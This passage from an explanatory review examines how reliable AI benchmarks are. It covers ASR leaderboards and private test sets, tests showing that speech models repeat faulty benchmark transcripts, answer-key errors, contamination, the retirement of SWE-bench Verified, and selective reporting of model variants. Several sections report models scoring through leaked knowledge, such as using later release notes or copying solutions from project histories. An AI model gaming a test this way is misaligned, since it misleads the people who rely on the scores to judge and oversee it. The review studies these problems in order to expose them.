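| Heart Cleveland | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% |

On the segmentation data, the linear method makes nearly six times as many errors as the best method, although the last column makes it look almost as good. Hand acknowledges this but replies that the difference affects only a small proportion of cases. The ratio would matter more to someone who has to correct each error manually.

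Other statisticians accepted only part of the argument. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that researchers oversell new methods but denied that this means there has been no important progress. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, gave more evidence for simple rules but described an exception to Hand's argument: a way to compare classifiers without knowing how serious each kind of error is or how common each class is. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, granted that there had been substantial advances and doubted only that they were as large in practice as people claimed. He also conceded that the ratio of errors might be a sensible measure for reading postcodes, where the data hardly change.

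The later experiments support Hand only in some settings. Small gains on the old CIFAR-10 images became larger on the new ones, while gains on ImageNet almost vanished on cassava leaves. In TabReD, the best method's typical error was only 1.6% lower than a plain linear model's for cooking times, but 17% lower for temperature forecasts.

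## Withheld recordings and signs of optimisation for public benchmarks

Recht and colleagues found little sign that developers had fitted their image classifiers to the original ImageNet pictures. There is now more reason for concern in speech recognition. The Open ASR Leaderboard had more than 710,000 visits between September 2023 and May 2026, and developers can test every change to a model on its public test sets before release. Some of the resulting gains may come from benchmark-specific optimisation, which exploits a benchmark's peculiarities and doesn't improve results on other recordings. Averaging doesn't remove such gains if developers tune for the whole set of benchmarks.

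### The leaderboard's private recordings

In May 2026 Hugging Face added 11 withheld test sets to the leaderboard. Together they contain about 30 hours of English speech from two data suppliers, Appen and DataoceanAI.

| Supplier | Scripted speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Appen | 5.4 hours (American, Australian, Canadian, Indian) | 4.7 hours (American, Indian) |
| DataoceanAI | 4.9 hours (American, British) | 14.8 hours (American, British) |

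Developers submit a model with its results on the public sets. The organisers check those results and run the model on the private recordings themselves. They publish five private averages: overall, scripted, conversational, American accents and other accents. They don't publish a score for any single set, because a developer could use it to tune a model to one supplier or accent. Visitors can add the private sets to the leaderboard's public average and see how many places each model moves.

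In an example from Appen (2026), Zoom's Scribe v1 rises from fourth place to first when the private sets are included, with an average WER of 6.24%, and the public leader, IBM's Granite Speech 4.1, drops to second. On the private sets alone, the top three are Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (8.46%), AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro (8.81%) and Scribe v1 (9.12%). None of these three is in Appen's list of the public top five, but that list can't be complete, since it omits Scribe v1, which was supposedly fourth.

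Appen considers such shifts a sign that public scores overstate how well some models generalise, but the private sets also differ from the public ones in content. About two thirds of the private hours are conversation, so a model that handles conversation well would rise even if no developer had tuned for the public tests. Telling the two explanations apart requires new recordings that closely resemble the public ones.

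### Suppliers that also sell training data

In a comment under the announcement, the researcher Wei Chu objected that both suppliers also offer training datasets to speech-recognition companies. A customer's model could then do well on the private sets because it had learned from similar recordings. Chu added that the leaderboard lacked good open datasets whose creators have no sales teams.

Hugging Face asked both suppliers not to give the test recordings to their clients, but it concedes that similar recordings could still help those clients. It uses more than one supplier to try to balance out the advantage of having bought data from one of them, though a developer who bought from both would benefit on all 11 sets. It also leaves the private sets out of the default average, which keeps the suppliers' customers from gaining an advantage in the main ranking. However, developers can still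 improve their place in that ranking by tuning for the public tests.

*Position*, a 2026 paper about India and AI leaderboards, argues that leaderboards lack independent governance and conflict-of-interest policies. An independent body could, for example, check what the suppliers sell to developers.

The testing company Artificial Analysis records its own withheld data, which avoids the problem with suppliers. Its *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) introduced a speech index that gives half the weight to a private set of 469 recordings, about four hours in total. The other half is split equally between two public benchmarks, VoxPopuli (speeches in the European Parliament) and Earnings22 (company earnings calls). The current version, 2.2, uses the same weights, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*. The private recordings consist of people reading out prompts written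 to resemble requests to voice agents, so half of the index still measures read speech.

### Three tests for optimisation

*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, which the voice company Hume AI released in August 2026, tests for benchmark optimisation more directly. It checks 11 widely used open models in three ways for output that matches the reference transcript even though the audio provides no basis for the match.

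The first test uses mistakes in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts. In one clip the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference leaves out "Thank you". *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird) reports that six of the 11 models left it out too. In another, the speaker mentions more than 1,600 amendments, but the reference has "more than 1 amendments", and four models wrote "1" or "one".

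To find such mistakes in bulk, the researchers compared the references with the output of four accurate models and counted an error wherever all four made the same correction. They found 1,113 errors in 745 clips, affecting about 3% of all words. Of the corrections, 93% matched those made by human annotators. The researchers then counted how often each model repeated the faulty reference.

| | Six models with the lowest WER | Other five models |
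|---|---|---|
| WER on VoxPopuli | 5.4–5.8% | 6.5% or more |
| Repeated errors, as identified by the four models | 18–30% | 2–9% |
| Repeated errors, as identified by human annotators | 38–52% | 7–19% |

Four of the five models in the last column also served on the panel that identified the errors, which could have made them look better. To prevent this, the researchers scored each of the four only on errors that the other three had flagged. The human corrections separate the two groups just as clearly, which removes the remaining doubt.

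In the second test, the researchers silenced every mention of a number in a clip, choosing numbers because the rest of a sentence seldom reveals them. On LibriSpeech, some of the strongest models produced the missing number in 30 to 40% of cases. Some numbers are easy to guess, so the researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the right number when the whole clip was silent, and subtracted it from the probability when only the number was silent. For several models, including the rest of the recording raised the probability considerably, but the increase was much smaller when a computer-generated voice unconnected to the benchmark read the same sentence.

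The third test concerns words with two spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli's references always have "Mr" and LibriSpeech's always have "Mister". Each model's score was the lower of two rates, how often it wrote "Mr" on VoxPopuli and how often it wrote "Mister" on LibriSpeech. A model that always writes "Mr" scores 0%, and one that picks at random scores at most about 50%. Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 50%, and some reached about 90%. Eight exceeded 50% on "any one" and "anyone", although both spellings occur within LibriSpeech. Switching spellings does users no harm, but a model can only do it this reliably if something in the sound, other than the words, distinguishes one set of recordings from another.

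### New recordings and cloned voices

A model might drop "Thank you" from every formal speech, whether or not it belongs to a benchmark. To check this, the researchers collected European Parliament recordings from June 2026, after all 11 models had finished training, and processed them the same way as VoxPopuli. The new reference transcripts contained the same kinds of mistakes as VoxPopuli's.

| | VoxPopuli | New parliamentary recordings |
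|---|---|---|
| Six models with the lowest WER | 22% | 15% |
| Other five models | 5% | 11% |

These rates of repeated errors are averages calculated from the study's results for each model. The gap between the groups shrinks from 17 percentage points on the old recordings to 4 on the new ones, so most of the difference is specific to the old recordings. One of the six, Microsoft's Phi-4, repeated about 19% of the errors on both sets. The other five models repeated more errors on the new recordings than on the old ones, so not every repeated error is a sign of optimisation.

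The results for silenced numbers varied more. Cohere Transcribe, which had repeated the most errors in the first test, recovered 18.5% of the numbers in VoxPopuli and 7.4% in the new speeches. Canary-Qwen, another of the six, recovered 5.1% and 6.2%, respectively.

The researchers also used cloned voices to change the speaker while keeping the words. Six models left out "Thank you" in the original clip, and five did so with a clone of the same speaker's voice. Only one left it out when the voice was cloned from a speaker in the new parliamentary recordings, and none did with a generic computer voice.

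Adding unrelated speech had a similar effect. When the researchers attached eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of each VoxPopuli clip, Cohere Transcribe's rate of repeated errors fell from 30% to 6%, and Higgs Audio's fell from 21% to 3%. The rate for IBM's Granite hardly changed. Attaching a piece of VoxPopuli to sentences spoken in the new voices raised the rate by 4 to 10 percentage points for five models, compared with attaching other speech of the same length. These models can evidently transcribe the disputed words correctly, but they follow the benchmark's transcripts when enough of the surrounding sound resembles the benchmark.

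With moderate noise added, three of the six models nearly stopped repeating the errors, but Cohere Transcribe, Granite and Phi-4 continued to repeat them. This is a problem for benchmarks that consist of old recordings with added noise.

The researchers don't know how the behaviour arises, but they mention leaked test data, memorisation, and choosing between versions of a model by their benchmark scores as possible causes. Speaker overlap doesn't seem to explain it. In the commonly used copy of VoxPopuli, 40% of the speakers in the test set also appear in the training set, but the six models repeated 22% of the errors for those speakers and 26% for the others. Most of the models with high rates had trained on less than a million hours of audio, whereas Qwen3-ASR, which has a low rate, had trained on 40 million. The results don't show that any developer cheated, since ordinary training on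 a benchmark's own training recordings could also teach a model the transcribers' habits.

### How much the score gains

If about 3% of the reference words in VoxPopuli are wrong, a model that repeats 22% of those errors would score roughly half a percentage point better than one that repeats 5%. The two groups of models are at least 0.7 points apart, so repeated errors could account for much of the difference.

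In a plain mean of eight benchmarks, half a point on one of them changes the average by about 0.06 points. That is too little to make a poor model look good, but it could change the order of the top three, where Srivastav and colleagues report gaps of only 0.05 points between neighbours. Similar optimisation on the other benchmarks would add to the advantage.

Faulty reference transcripts also make accurate models score worse. Artificial Analysis hand-corrected the transcripts of both public benchmarks in its index, which lowered average WER by 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on Earnings22. On VoxPopuli, OpenAI's Whisper Large v3, which had repeated the fewest errors in the Hume study, improved by 5.1 points. Google's Chirp 2 was the only model that got worse, by 1.4 points.

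No single model wins on the corrected transcripts either. Among the models in the index, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 came first on the private recordings and the earnings calls, while Gemini 3 Pro came first on VoxPopuli, with 1.7% error against 1.8%.

The Open ASR Leaderboard now has a tab called "Benchmark fitting" that shows how often each model repeats VoxPopuli's errors and switches spellings, according to Lebryk and colleagues. A high rate is a reason to distrust a narrow lead, but it doesn't mean the model is a bad choice. Cohere Transcribe still ranked in the top ten of about 40 systems on private recordings that Hume had collected for another benchmark.

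### Noise, accents and conversation

That benchmark, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, July 2026), tested speech recognisers from 16 organisations on about 17 hours of English. Hume AI sells voice systems itself, so it has a commercial interest in how customers judge other companies' models. It has published the scripts for the three optimisation tests so others can repeat them, but it keeps the benchmark's recordings private.

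The recordings form four sets: accents, emotional speech, background sound and conversation. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the four word error rates. ElevenLabs' Scribe has the lowest average, 6.72%, but the sets differ greatly in difficulty even for the leading systems.

| Condition | WER of the ten leading systems |
|---|---|
| Speech with music in the background | 2.6–4.0% |
| Native accents | 4.4–7.0% |
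| Conversation | 6.5–8.8% |
| Second-language accents, such as Indian, Nigerian and Filipino | 6.6–13.0% |
| Speech with background noise, such as traffic or a crowd | 12.5–19.5% |

The median WER across all systems was 4.84% with music and 20.45% with noise. The researchers suggest that background voices are hard to filter out because they are also speech. CrisperWhisper was the most extreme case, with a WER of 7.3% with music and 57.2% with noise. A combined score for "background sound" would mislead both a podcast producer, who could use CrisperWhisper, and a restaurant that wants to transcribe orders, which could not.

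Systems with similar averages also differ in how much their accuracy varies by accent. Scribe's WER was 2.2 points higher for non-native speakers than for native ones, while the gap for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro was 8.0 points. This difference between systems is much less visible when standard American is compared with all other accents, because the second group mixes non-native accents with other native ones, which are fairly easy. The accent set has only ten clips for each of 23 accents, so it can reveal a broad difference like this but can't show which system is best for a particular accent.

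All ten leading systems also made more mistakes on excited or amused speech than on angry or frightened speech. Scribe's error rates, for example, were 7.8% and 4.2% respectively. Ayllon and colleagues think the usual training data contain too little laughter and excitement.

Scribe leads on the other three sets but comes third on conversation, with an error of 7.32%, behind Qwen3-ASR-1.7B at 6.45% and Google's Chirp 3 at 7.05%. A buyer who picked Scribe for its overall average and used it for conversation would have a selection loss of about 0.9 points. The researchers conclude that results on clean benchmarks predict real performance least well for conversation, but they base this on the changed order of the leaders and don't report a correlation between public averages and results on conversation.

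### The same sentences in noisy rooms

Recordings usually differ in vocabulary and speakers as well as in sound. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, changed only the sound. They recorded 15 people reading sentences in a room without echoes, and kept 889 recordings. They used a simulator to add the echoes of 14 furnished rooms and background noise at three levels. The test recordings are private and the speech is new, so no model could have been trained on it.

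| Condition | Mean WER of 15 leading systems | Best and worst of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone, no noise | 4.4% | 3.8–5.4% |
| In a room, little noise | 10.1% | 6.7–15.1% |
| In a room, moderate noise | 20.5% | 13.9–29.5% |
| In a room, heavy noise | 41.3% | 28.4–57.0% |

The choice of system made a difference of at most 1.6 points close to the microphone but nearly 29 points in heavy noise. Strongly compressed versions of larger models kept up with the rest on clean speech but fell furthest behind in noise. The smallest Whisper model, which was outside the leading 15, reached a WER of 137% in heavy noise because it inserted phrases nobody had said.

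The benchmark ranks systems by plain average over these four conditions. Scores vary about twenty times as much in heavy noise as on clean speech, so the noisiest condition largely determines the ranking. This ranking suits a company that makes smart speakers for busy kitchens, but someone who records dictation with a headset would need the clean-speech scores in the first row.

The rooms are simulated, so the researchers compared simulated and measured echoes for a real office furnished in three different ways. The resulting error rates differed by 1.7 points on average. This supports the simulation for that office but provides little evidence about other buildings.

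### Languages and regions of India

*Voice of India* uses a mostly private test set with a much larger and more varied group of speakers. It contains 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversation in 15 languages, from 36,691 people. The amount of speech from each region is proportional to its population. Spelling varies in many Indian languages, so the scoring accepts several valid versions of each transcript.

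Sarvam Audio, the best overall of the 14 systems the researchers tested, had a word error rate of 5.0% in Hindi and 24.8% in Maithili. The average error rate for four systems that support all 15 languages ranged from about 4% to 44% across districts. Actual calls may be even harder to transcribe, because the researchers removed clips with poor sound before building the test.

OpenAI's two systems show how an average over languages can mislead. Across all 15 languages, the plain mean WER is 65% for GPT-4o Transcribe and 72% for the smaller GPT-4o Mini Transcribe. But the smaller system made fewer errors in nine languages, including Hindi, where its WER was 19.6% against 33.9%. Its average is worse mainly because of its error rates of 296% in Gujarati and 168% in Malayalam. A company with only Hindi-speaking customers would choose the worse of the two if it relied on the average, though several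 other systems had Hindi error rates below 10%.

The study also compares six systems' results on the telephone conversations with their results on FLEURS, a public benchmark of read sentences in many languages. Systems that did well on FLEURS often did much worse on the conversations. The researchers point out that public test sets are vulnerable to overfitting, but telephone conversation is also harder than read speech. Unlike the test on the new parliamentary recordings, this comparison can't separate the two causes.

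*A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Dahal and Dahal, 2026) reports an even larger contrast. Four older models with published error rates of 2 to 4% on LibriSpeech got 38 to 55% of the words wrong in recordings of 57 speakers from Nepal. The speakers recorded themselves remotely, and the LibriSpeech figures come from the developers' documentation, so the accent is only one of several possible reasons for the gap. The two large models did better than the two small ones on both tests. The large Conformer model led Whisper Large by 0.8 percentage points on LibriSpeech, but the two were practically level on the Nepali recordings.

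The Open ASR Leaderboard has since added test sets for Indian English and Hindi, with 4,888 speakers from hundreds of districts. Bezzam, Banga and colleagues report in *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* that the public and private parts share no speakers, so a model cannot gain an advantage on the private part by learning the voices in the public one. Each clip is labelled with details such as the speaker's region, age and type of phone. In Indian English, models with nearly identical overall scores differed substantially between regions, so a company that serves one region can use these labels to compare models on speakers from there.

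## Audits of benchmarks: wrong answers, leaked items and selective reporting

Some speech models scored better on VoxPopuli because they repeated mistakes in its transcripts. Language-model benchmarks have similar faults, and researchers have looked for them by checking answer keys, training data and how developers choose which scores to publish. Such an audit can show that a score is unsound, for example because the key marks correct answers as wrong, but it can't by itself show that the benchmark ranks models in the wrong order for real use. A fault that lowers every model's score by five points doesn't change the order, and few audits include target data.

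### How researchers design benchmarks

Bean and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, audited the design of benchmarks rather than individual questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model cut them to 522, and 29 experts kept 445. Each paper was assigned to one expert, who answered a set of questions about it. A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement).

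Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions concerned disputed ideas such as "harmlessness". In 12.3% of cases, the researchers took all their questions from whatever data was easiest to get. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

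- Define what the benchmark measures.
- Keep other skills from affecting the score.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task.
- State the limits of any reused data.
- Prepare for leaks, for instance by holding some questions back.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the models' errors.
- Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

The review applies this list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and finds the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics. It is more cautious about treating GSM8K scores as a measure of logical reasoning. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and it doesn't test whether well-designed benchmarks predict real-world performance better.

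The review also found that 42.6% of the benchmarks reuse data from earlier ones. If two benchmarks in an average share questions, those questions and any faults in them count twice.

### Wrong answer keys

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues found wrong labels throughout ten popular benchmarks. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites that study as showing that even a small share of wrong labels can substantially distort rankings.

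In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 15 older benchmarks. Many people assumed that the few errors models still made on them were caused by faults in the benchmarks. The researchers gave each question to several language models and inspected every question on which at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed badly written questions, such as a GSM8K problem that mentions ten cattle stalls and then twenty. This method misses questions on which every model agrees with a wrong key.

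On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faulty questions or reference answers, but the rest were real errors. On most of the corrected benchmarks, none of the models, all from January 2025 or earlier, answered every question correctly. Several couldn't work out what "got full of ink" after somebody stirred coffee with a pen. People who dismissed the last 5% of errors as noise therefore overlooked real weaknesses.

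### Four error rates for one benchmark

The most alarming figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which gives invalid-question rates from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K. The report takes them from Truong and colleagues, who looked for questions that strong models were no more likely to answer correctly than weak ones. Experts then checked the 50 most suspicious-looking questions on each of nine benchmarks.

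The AI Index appears to have misread the result. According to the Stanford AI Lab's account of the study, the numbers on the original chart are counts of invalid questions. So experts rejected 42 of the 50 most suspicious GSM8K questions, or 84%, which is also the highest success rate that Truong and colleagues report. This rate is weak evidence about the other questions, which looked less suspicious.

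| Figure for GSM8K | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 42% | 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions, printed as a percentage |
| About 30% | Invalid questions among the first 100, nearly all because of the automatic grader |
| 8.8% | 88 of 997 questions that human annotators marked as invalid |
| 5% | The rate stated in the text of both papers |

The last two figures are meant to describe the same annotations, but the counts support the higher one. Vendrow and colleagues also removed 26 of the 300 GSM8K questions they checked (8.7%). A Stanford University news article (2025) repeats the lower figure of one in twenty and applies it to benchmarks in general.

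The 30% figure is higher because it includes grading faults, such as a program that rejects "$4.00" when the answer key has "4". These faults depend on the software that runs the benchmark, so another leaderboard could use the same questions and have far fewer. Corrections can greatly change a single model's rank. On GSM8K, the revision moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom to second from the top.

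Truong and colleagues' method assumes that a benchmark measures one general ability. If it measures two, the method may flag sound questions about the less common one, so experts still need to check the results.

### What scores of 94% and 95% can mean

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. Model A scores 95% and model B scores 94%. These scores could arise in at least two ways.

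| | Right on the 950 sound questions | Matches the wrong key on the other 50 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: model A | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Case 1: model B | 940 | 0 | 94% |
| Case 2: model A | 930 | 20 | 95% |
| Case 2: model B | 940 | 0 | 94% |

In the first case, A answers all the sound questions correctly and B makes ten mistakes. In the second, A makes twice as many mistakes as B but ranks higher because it gives 20 of the key's wrong answers. It might give them because it reproduces a common misconception that the key's writers held, or because the benchmark was in its training data. We can't tell from the scores alone which case is true.

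A one-point lead could also be due to chance. If the models' marks differ on 40 questions, that lead means A was marked correct on 25 of them and B on 15. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

Averaging over several benchmarks reduces errors that favour different models on different benchmarks. But if 5% of the answers in every answer key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly still averages 95%, and a model that has learned the wrong answers on all the benchmarks still has an advantage.

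### Detecting leaked items

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Researchers have four main ways to detect it:

- They search the training data for passages that match the test. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 by looking for shared runs of 13 words. Outsiders seldom have the data, and rewording defeats the search.
- They measure how predictable the model finds a test item. Unusually high probabilities suggest that it has seen the text.
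- They plant a unique string in the benchmark's files. A model that can reproduce the string has seen them.
- They compare the model's score on the original questions with its score on reworded or newly written ones.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data, for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. A text search can miss many of these items. They searched 1% of the general training text and all the data from the later stages of training. They found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. Standard filters, all combined, removed only 11% of the CodeForces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP matches. They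 also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and Olmo's developers have since dealt with those copies.

The researchers then trained models on reworded items from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at the rate they estimate for real training data, about four items in 10,000. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points, even on MuSR questions that had no reworded copy in the training data. In most of their experiments, training on copies of one benchmark barely raised scores on related benchmarks. A ten-point gain on one leaked benchmark would then raise the average of ten benchmarks by one point, but the average would rise by ten points if all ten had leaked to the same extent.

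### How much leaks change scores and rankings

Finding a test item in the training data doesn't show how much it helped the model. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured that effect with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task had four possible values, and the correct one couldn't be determined from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model, each with the answers to a different half of the tasks, so for every task one version had seen the answer and the other hadn't.

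The versions that weren't trained on the answers scored about 25%, which is what guessing would produce. Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and the programming language, even though the training data repeated each answer dozens of times. The gains mostly persisted when Singh reworded the tasks. Their size can't be used to estimate the effect on commercial models, because Singh applied the extra training at less than half strength.

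Leaks may also help some models more than others. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small language models on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. So a leaked test could widen the gaps between models even if every developer's data contained it.

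The best evidence that leaked questions rarely change model rankings comes from Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They tested 47 public models on the original and reworded questions of four benchmarks. The rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was 0.972.

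The test can detect large leaks. Xiao and Cheng also examined models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and one of them fell 17 places on GSM8K when they reworded the questions. Among the public models, they found only three clear cases of unequal contamination in 188 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, with an apparent advantage of 16 points on the original wording.

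This result has three limits. The models are fairly old (Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, for example), and newer training methods can hide memorisation. The comparison with reworded questions also missed models trained on the reworded questions themselves, and Spiesberger and colleagues' results suggest that such material is common. The 47 models differ widely in quality, so the high correlation is weak evidence about the order of the top few.

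The comparison also can't detect a leak that helps all models equally, so the title's claim that contamination inflates scores rests mainly on earlier studies.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a language model gets a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and must change the code to fix the bug. The project's own tests, which the model can't see, determine whether the change works. Some tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Scores on this version became standard in announcements of new models.

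In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the company's reasons, including an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that wasn't in the task description, and others checked for features it didn't specify.

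That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure real progress.

Some models had information about the tasks beyond what they were given. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning used information from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced parts of the original fixes or task descriptions. In one case, Gemini did so when given little more than the task's identification number.

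The audit gives good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that the models were ranked in the wrong order. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points each model had gained. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI also didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate the ranking without the faulty tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish such audit results, along with a separate score on the cleaner tasks.

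OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so a model's score could be too low or too high.

Both benchmarks take tasks from the history of software projects, where programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, so an average that included both would count the same kind of fault twice. Dropping a flawed benchmark is often better than relying on the others to outweigh it. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

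### Publishing the best of several variants

A score can mislead even when the questions and answers are sound. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Cohere and several universities, examined data on two million comparisons. It found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. The paper discloses that Cohere has its own models on the leaderboard.

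This practice raises scores even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each has a true score of 1200, but the measured scores vary by chance with a standard error of 5 or 11 points. The table shows the expected measured score of the top-scoring variant.

| Variants tested | Standard error of 5 | Standard error of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1203 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1208 | 1217 |
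| 27 | 1210 | 1222 |
| 50 | 1211 | 1225 |

The gain grows quickly at first and then slowly. Even ten points can matter among the leaders, since the top two companies were eight points apart in March 2026, according to the AI Index.

In a small experiment, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model to LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the margin of error. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best result exploits such chance differences.

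The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. The paper reports simulated gains of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches a standard error of 5 in the table. The higher figures require variants that differ in quality, in which case part of the gain comes from picking a better model, which also benefits users.

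LMArena adds that the bias fades as new votes come in. If half of a model's votes were cast after the selection, about half of the bias remains. LMArena denies favouring large companies and says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

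The effect on an average depends on how the developer selects the scores to report. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants on ten benchmarks, each with an independent standard error of 11 points. If it publishes the variant with the best average, the expected gain is about 7 points, compared with 22 on a single benchmark, because averaging reduces the chance variation. If it instead reports the best score any variant achieved on each benchmark, every score and the average rise by about 22 points, but no customer could obtain a model with that set of scores.

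## Language models: how scores on different benchmarks move together

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared models' scores on pairs of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

Some of these benchmark pairs share only a few models, often released years apart. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations, the opposite of the effect of range restriction.

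### Principal component analysis on a small table

Researchers often use principal component analysis to measure how much the scores on different benchmarks have in common. It replaces the scores with a few weighted sums of them, called components, that keep as much of the variation between models as possible. Here are four invented models and their scores.

| | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Mean |
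|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 76% | 70% | 64% | 70% |
| Model 2 | 48% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Model 3 | 52% | 40% | 28% | 40% |
| Model 4 | 24% | 30% | 36% | 30% |

The analysis first subtracts each benchmark's mean, which is 50 for all three. It then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, where the squared weights must add up to 1. For this table the three weights are equal (0.58 each), so this first component orders the models exactly as their average scores do. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are 0.71 for mathematics, 0 for science and −0.71 for coding, so it separates models that are relatively good at mathematics from those relatively good at coding.

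The squared differences from 50 add up to 3,720 across the table. The first component accounts for 3,000 of this, or 81%, and the second for the other 720, or 19%. Although the first component explains most of the variation, a buyer who chose a coding model by its mean score would pick the wrong one, because model 1 leads by ten points on the mean but is eight points behind model 2 on coding.

A large first component is largely a restatement of the fact that the benchmarks correlate. If k benchmarks vary equally and every pair correlates at R, the first component's share of the variation is

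(1 + (k − 1)R) / k

Seven benchmarks that all correlate at 0.77 would give 80%.

### A general component and "Claudiness"

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, reports that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto analysed 77 models on seven benchmarks in 2024. They found that the first principal component explained about 80% of the variation in scores and the first three together explained 96.7%. They could also use components from the weaker models' scores to predict how stronger models would do on harder tasks.

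In a later analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained less of the variation, about half. It had positive weights of similar size on a wide range of benchmarks. The analysis covered only benchmarks created since 2023, including tests of video and of operating a computer, which may be one reason for the lower figure. Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from the five most similar models.

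The second component was only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. These are the benchmarks with the largest weights on the second component.

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
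| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | simple physics in pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the errors of their one-number index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than the index predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. They call this weak evidence that developers optimise for different things.

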